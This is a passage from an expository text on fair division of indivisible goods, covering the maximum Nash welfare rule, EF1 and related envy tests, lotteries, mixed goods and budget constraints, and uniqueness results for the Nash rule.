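Multiplying the two inequalities gives $v_{kg}(u_i + v_{ig}) < v_{ig}u_k$, which rearranges to

$$(u_i + v_{ig})(u_k - v_{kg}) > u_i u_k.$$

So moving *g* to *i* would raise the product, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as large as possible.

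To compare this with the divisible case, we can use a condition from Lin, Wu and Zhou (2025), in *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair*. If moving a whole item from *k* to *i* cannot raise the product, then

$$\frac{v_{ig}}{u_i + v_{ig}} \le \frac{v_{kg}}{u_k}.$$

The condition for small transfers was the same except that the denominator on the left was just $u_i$. Adding up over *k*'s bundle makes the right-hand side 1, as before. If $v^*$ is the most that *i* values any single item in that bundle, each denominator on the left is at most $u_i + v^*$, and therefore

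$$u_i(x_k) \le u_i + v^*.$$

For divisible goods, the bound was $u_i$. For indivisible items, the error is the value of one item, and removing that item ends the envy. If we cut every item into a thousand equal pieces, the error would shrink to a thousandth of an item's value.

A stricter test, EFX, requires that removing *any* one item from the envied bundle end the envy, even the least valuable one. According to Lin and colleagues, the Nash rule passes this test when everyone values each item at one of the same two amounts. If each person has their own two positive values, the rule guarantees that they value their own bundle at least two thirds as much as any other bundle with any one item removed. With three possible values, the rule guarantees no fixed fraction.

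### When someone must go without

If three people share two paintings, somebody gets nothing, so the product of their utilities is always zero. Every allocation therefore maximises the product, including one that gives both paintings to the same person.

Caragiannis and colleagues therefore define the rule in two stages. We first find a largest group of people who can all have positive utility at once, and then maximise the product of utilities within that group. Everyone else gets nothing. If there are several largest groups, we can choose any of them.

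The result is still EF1. Suppose Carol gets nothing and would still envy Bob whichever single item were removed from his bundle. Bob has an item he values, and Carol must value one of his other items, because otherwise removing the first would end her envy. Giving her that other item would leave both with positive utility, so the group of people with positive utility was not as large as possible.

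Maximising the product is NP-hard when items must stay whole, unlike in the divisible case. Caragiannis and colleagues still solve problems with 50 people and 150 items in under 30 seconds when each person divides 1,000 points among the items. The fair-division website Spliddit adopted the rule in May 2016. A user had complained that when three people valued five items equally, the site's previous method gave three items to one person and one to each of the others. The Nash rule gives two people two items each and the third person one.

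### Rounding and market prices

Another approach is to solve the divisible problem first and then give each divided item to someone who had part of it. In the example, the divisible solution gives Ann one canister and a third of the other. If Bob gets the divided canister, the result is the Nash allocation for whole items, but if Ann gets it, the result is the first row of the table, which is not EF1. Caragiannis and colleagues started with this idea and found a problem in which every such assignment fails EF1.

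In *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations*, Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish keep the market prices but give up equal budgets. They start with an efficient allocation of whole items and prices at which everyone holds only items that give them the best value per token. They then move items between people and adjust the prices, preserving this property, until spending is nearly equal. Spending is nearly equal when, for any two people *i* and *k*, removing some item from *k*'s bundle makes it cost no more than *i*'s.

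This makes the allocation EF1. If $\alpha$ is the most value per token that *i* can get from anything, then *i*'s own bundle is worth $\alpha$ times its cost, and *k*'s bundle without that item is worth to *i* at most $\alpha$ times what the remaining items cost. In the canister example, suitable prices are 3 tokens for each canister and 2 for the day. Ann spends 3 tokens and Bob 5, but without the day Bob's bundle costs 3, the same as Ann's.

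The prices also guarantee *fractional efficiency*, which means that nobody could gain without someone else losing, even if the items could be split. This is stronger than efficiency among whole items. Suppose Ann values a sketch at 1 and a painting at 2, and Bob values them at 1 and 3. If Ann has the painting and Bob has the sketch, no other allocation of whole items helps one of them without hurting the other. But giving Ann the sketch and half the painting, and Bob the other half, would keep Ann's utility at 2 and raise Bob's from 1 to 1.5.

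Barman, Krishnamurthy and Vaish prove that an EF1 and fractionally efficient allocation always exists when values are additive. When values are also whole numbers, their algorithm finds an EF1 and efficient allocation in time polynomial in the number of people, the number of items and the largest value. The algorithm is fast if the values are small, but adding a few digits to the largest value can make it much slower. They present the method as a constructive extension of Varian's method, with nearly equal spending in place of equal budgets. It need not select the allocation with the largest product.

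### A lottery over whole items

For the sketch and the painting, the Nash rule gives Bob the painting because the product of their values is then 3 instead of 2. Ann gets the sketch, which is only a third of the value she places on the two items together. If similar pairs arrive every year, Bob gets the better item each time.

Freeman and colleagues use a lottery to avoid this. They compute the Nash allocation as if the items were divisible and treat the fractions as probabilities. Ann gets the sketch for certain and a 25% chance of the painting, and Bob gets a 75% chance of the painting. Ann's expected utility is 1.5, the same as she would get from Bob's chances. Bob's is 2.25, compared with 1.75 from Ann's chances. Before the draw, neither envies the other, and the lottery is also efficient and group fair.

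When there are many items, drawing separately for each could leave someone with far less than their expected value. Freeman and colleagues adapt a method by Budish and co-authors to prevent this. For each person, it ranks the items by value and keeps the number they receive from their top one, top two, top three and so on within one of the expected number. Some lottery over allocations that meet these limits always gives the right probabilities. If a person's bundle is worth less than its expected value, adding one item they had a chance of getting but missed would make up the shortfall. If it is worth more, removing one item they were not certain to get would cancel the excess.

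The condition on small transfers then limits envy after the draw. Removing at most one item from *k*'s bundle leaves items that *k* values at no more than *k*'s expected utility. Adding up the condition over these remaining items shows that *i* values them at no more than *i*'s own expected utility. Adding at most one missed item to *i*'s bundle makes it worth at least that much to *i*. So *i* would not envy *k* if we added one item to *i*'s bundle and removed one from *k*'s.

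This is weaker than EF1. If Ann wins both items, Bob has nothing and still envies her for the sketch after we remove the painting. He stops envying her only if we also imagine him with a painting. The draw also guarantees that everyone would have at least 1/*n* of the total value, by their own valuation, if they received one more item.

Freeman and colleagues prove that in general we cannot strengthen the guarantee to EF1. In the example, an allocation is EF1 only if each person gets one item. Giving Ann the painting is not fractionally efficient, so a lottery that is always EF1 and fractionally efficient must give it to Bob every time. Ann then expects less than half of her total value. Any lottery that is efficient before the draw is fractionally efficient after it, so no lottery here has all three of the properties in the table:

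| Lottery | Expected utilities for Ann and Bob | No envy before the draw | Efficient before the draw | Always EF1 after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the sketch, and the painting with a 25% chance | 1.5 and 2.25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| A coin toss decides who gets the painting, and the other gets the sketch | 1.5 and 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bob always gets the painting and Ann the sketch | 1 and 3 | No | Yes | Yes |

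If we give up efficiency, a lottery can always be envy-free before the draw and EF1 after it. Freeman and colleagues run the probabilistic serial rule until each person has consumed one item's worth. They then draw one whole item for each person, with probabilities equal to the fractions consumed, remove the drawn items, and repeat. Everyone likes the item they get in one round at least as much as anything left for the next, so the argument that turn-taking is EF1 applies here too. Freeman and colleagues left open whether the final allocation could also be efficient among allocations of whole items.

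### Paintings and money together

An inheritance may include both paintings and money. Requiring no envy at all is then too strict, but EF1 may be too lenient, since money can always compensate someone for a small difference. Nishimura and Sumita (2023), in *Envy-freeness and maximum Nash welfare for mixed divisible and indivisible goods*, compare four tests, which differ in when they allow Ann to envy Bob:

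| Test | Envy that the test allows | Does the Nash rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| EFXM | Bob has no divisible goods, and removing any item ends the envy | In the special cases below |
| EFM | Bob has no divisible goods, and removing some item ends the envy | Not in general |
| Weak EFM | Bob's divisible goods are worth nothing to Ann, and removing some item ends the envy | Not in general |
| EF1M | Bob has an indivisible item, and removing some item ends the envy | Always, with additive values |

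The proof for EF1M combines the two transfer arguments. If Ann envies Bob by more than EF1M allows, we consider the part of his bundle with the lowest ratio of his value to hers. Giving her a small amount of that part raises the product of utilities if it is divisible, and giving her the whole item does so if it is not.

The rule can fail even weak EFM. Suppose two paintings are worth 1.2 each to Ann and 1 each to Bob, and a sum of money is worth 1 to both. The Nash rule gives each of them one painting and splits the money 40% to Ann and 60% to Bob. Both have a utility of 1.6, but Ann envies Bob because she values his share at 1.8. Moving money to her would lower the product of their utilities, because their utilities are equal and money is worth the same to both. Giving her a small part of Bob's painting would raise the product, but the painting is indivisible.

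Nishimura and Sumita prove that the rule passes EFXM if nobody receives worthless slivers and one of three conditions holds:

- Every good is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, and utilities are linear in the divisible goods.
- Every indivisible item is worth 0 or 1, and everyone values the divisible goods in the same way, as they might with money.
- Everyone has the same values for everything.

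They credit Bei and co-authors with proving that an EFM allocation always exists and with pointing out that EFM may be incompatible with efficiency.

### Diminishing returns and budgets

The factor of two that appeared with diminishing returns also appears with indivisible items. Values are *submodular* if an item never adds more value to a bundle than to any part of that bundle. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the Nash rule may then fail EF1. They also show that some item can be removed from *k*'s bundle so that adding the rest to *i*'s bundle would at most double *i*'s utility. The rest is therefore worth at most twice as much to *i* as *i*'s own bundle.

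Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2024), in *Constrained Fair and Efficient Allocations*, apply this result to limits such as "at most two items from each category". They define a person's value for a bundle as the value of the best part of it that the person may keep, which makes the values submodular. The same factor of two therefore holds for these limits and for the broader class of matroid constraints.

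The problem is harder with budgets. *Budget-feasible Maximum Nash Social Welfare Allocation is Almost Envy-free* (Wu, Li and Gan, 2020) studies the case where each item has a cost and each person has a limit on the total cost of their items. Only feasible envy counts, as with the two jobs earlier. The Nash rule then guarantees that Ann's bundle is worth at least a quarter of any part of Bob's that fits within her limit, after we remove some item from that part.

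A quarter is the best possible guarantee. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same values and can each hold items with a total cost of up to 1. One large item costs 1 and is worth 1.01, and a hundred small items each cost 0.01 and are worth 0.04. Giving Ann the large item and Bob all the small ones makes the product 1.01 × 4 = 4.04, while dividing the small items equally gives only 2 × 2 = 4. Maximising Nash welfare therefore leaves Ann with 1.01, although Bob's bundle would be worth 3.96 to her even without one of its items.

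The proof shows where the factor of four comes from. Suppose that part of Bob's bundle fits within Ann's limit and, even with any one item removed, is worth more than four times as much to her as her own bundle. Set aside the item in that part that Bob values most, and split the rest of the part into two piles so that Bob would lose at most half his utility if either pile were taken. One of the piles is worth more than twice Ann's bundle to her. Taking it more than doubles her utility, even if she has to discard everything she had to make room for it. Bob keeps at least half of his utility, so the product rises.

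When items are small, Ann can give up just enough to make room, as in the divisible case, and the guarantee approaches 1/2. If every limit is at least $\kappa$ times the cost of every item, Wu and colleagues prove a factor of $1/2 - 5/\kappa^{1/4}$. This convergence is so slow that the formula improves on 1/4 only when $\kappa$ is above 160,000. They also prove a factor of 3/11 whenever $\kappa$ is at least 2.

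### Is it the only rule that works?

A *welfarist* rule chooses the allocation that maximises a score that depends only on people's utilities. The rule is *additive* if the score is a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$, as it is for the rules compared on a cake. The Nash rule is the case where $f$ is the logarithm.

Suksompong (2022), in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods*, proved that the Nash rule is the only additive welfarist rule that is EF1 whenever everyone can have positive utility. Suppose there are 2*k* identical items, each worth *y* to Ann and *z* to Bob, and one extra item worth slightly less than *z* to Bob and nothing to Ann. Bob gets the extra item, and EF1 then requires an equal split of the others. Moving one of Bob's identical items to Ann must therefore not raise the score, which is the sum of $f$ applied to each person's utility. Letting the extra item's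 value approach *z* shows that $f((k+1)y) - f(ky)$ is at most $f((k+1)z) - f(kz)$. Swapping *y* and *z* gives the reverse inequality, so the two are equal. Going from *k* to *k* + 1 items must then add the same amount to the score whatever each item is worth, and only a logarithm does this for every *k*.

*Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Yuen and Suksompong, 2023) removes the restriction to additive scores. It assumes only that the score is continuous and strictly increasing when utilities are positive. A similar example shows that raising one person's utility by a factor of (*k* + 1)/*k* and lowering another's by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. Repeating such steps produces every rational factor, and continuity extends the result to irrational factors, so the score depends only on the product of utilities.

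Other additive rules may still pass on narrower classes of problems. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen (2024), in *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules*, worked out several cases:

| Problems | Additive rules that are always EF1 |
|---|---|
| Each person values all items equally, but the value may differ between people | Only the Nash rule |
| Every item has one of the same two values for everyone | Only the Nash rule |
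| Everyone has the same total value, with three or more people | Only the Nash rule |
| Everyone has the same total value, with two people | Others too |
| All values are whole numbers | Others too |

The last row matters in practice because Spliddit accepts only whole numbers. One alternative is the *harmonic rule*, which scores a utility of *u* as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*u*. In an example with four people, the Nash rule produces utilities of 4, 1, 1 and 1, and the harmonic rule produces 4, 0, 3 and 4. Both allocations are EF1 and efficient. The Nash rule avoids giving anyone zero, however much the others lose. Whether that is fair here depends on how much the second person's single unit matters.

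Celine, Suksompong and Teh proved in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (October 2026) that the Nash rule remains unique even under much weaker tests. One test lets people remove any fixed number of items from an envied bundle. The other requires only that everyone would have 1/*n* of their total value after receiving that many extra items. No other welfarist rule that meets Yuen and Suksompong's conditions passes either test, even if each person values all items equally.

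For example, suppose a rule maximises the sum of the square roots of utilities. Ann values each of 500 identical items at 1 and Bob values each at 4. The rule gives Ann 100 items and Bob 400, so we would have to remove 300 of Bob's items to end her envy. With ten times as many items, we would have to remove 3,000. The Nash rule gives each of them half of the items in both cases.

The general proof also lets the number of identical items grow. A fixed number of items becomes a negligible fraction of the whole, so under either test the split must approach equality. If $x_i$ is person *i*'s utility from an equal split, the utilities $x_i$ must score at least as high as any positive utilities $y_i$ with $\sum_i y_i/x_i = n$. Raising one person's utility by 1% and lowering another's by 1% keeps this sum at *n*, so it cannot raise the score. We can combine many ever smaller changes of this kind,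 in both directions, to show again that only the product of the utilities matters.

These theorems do not automatically apply to divisible goods. If the only good is a tank of fuel that Ann and Bob share, removing one good from Bob's bundle removes all his fuel, so every division is EF1. The theorems also restrict only how a rule allocates whole items, which a rule for divisible goods never has to do.

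But we can adapt the last proof by starting from proportionality. If *n* people share one tank, proportionality requires an equal split, and the inequality above follows without any limit. This extends the result Segal-Halevi and Sziklai proved for additive scores on a cake to non-additive scores.
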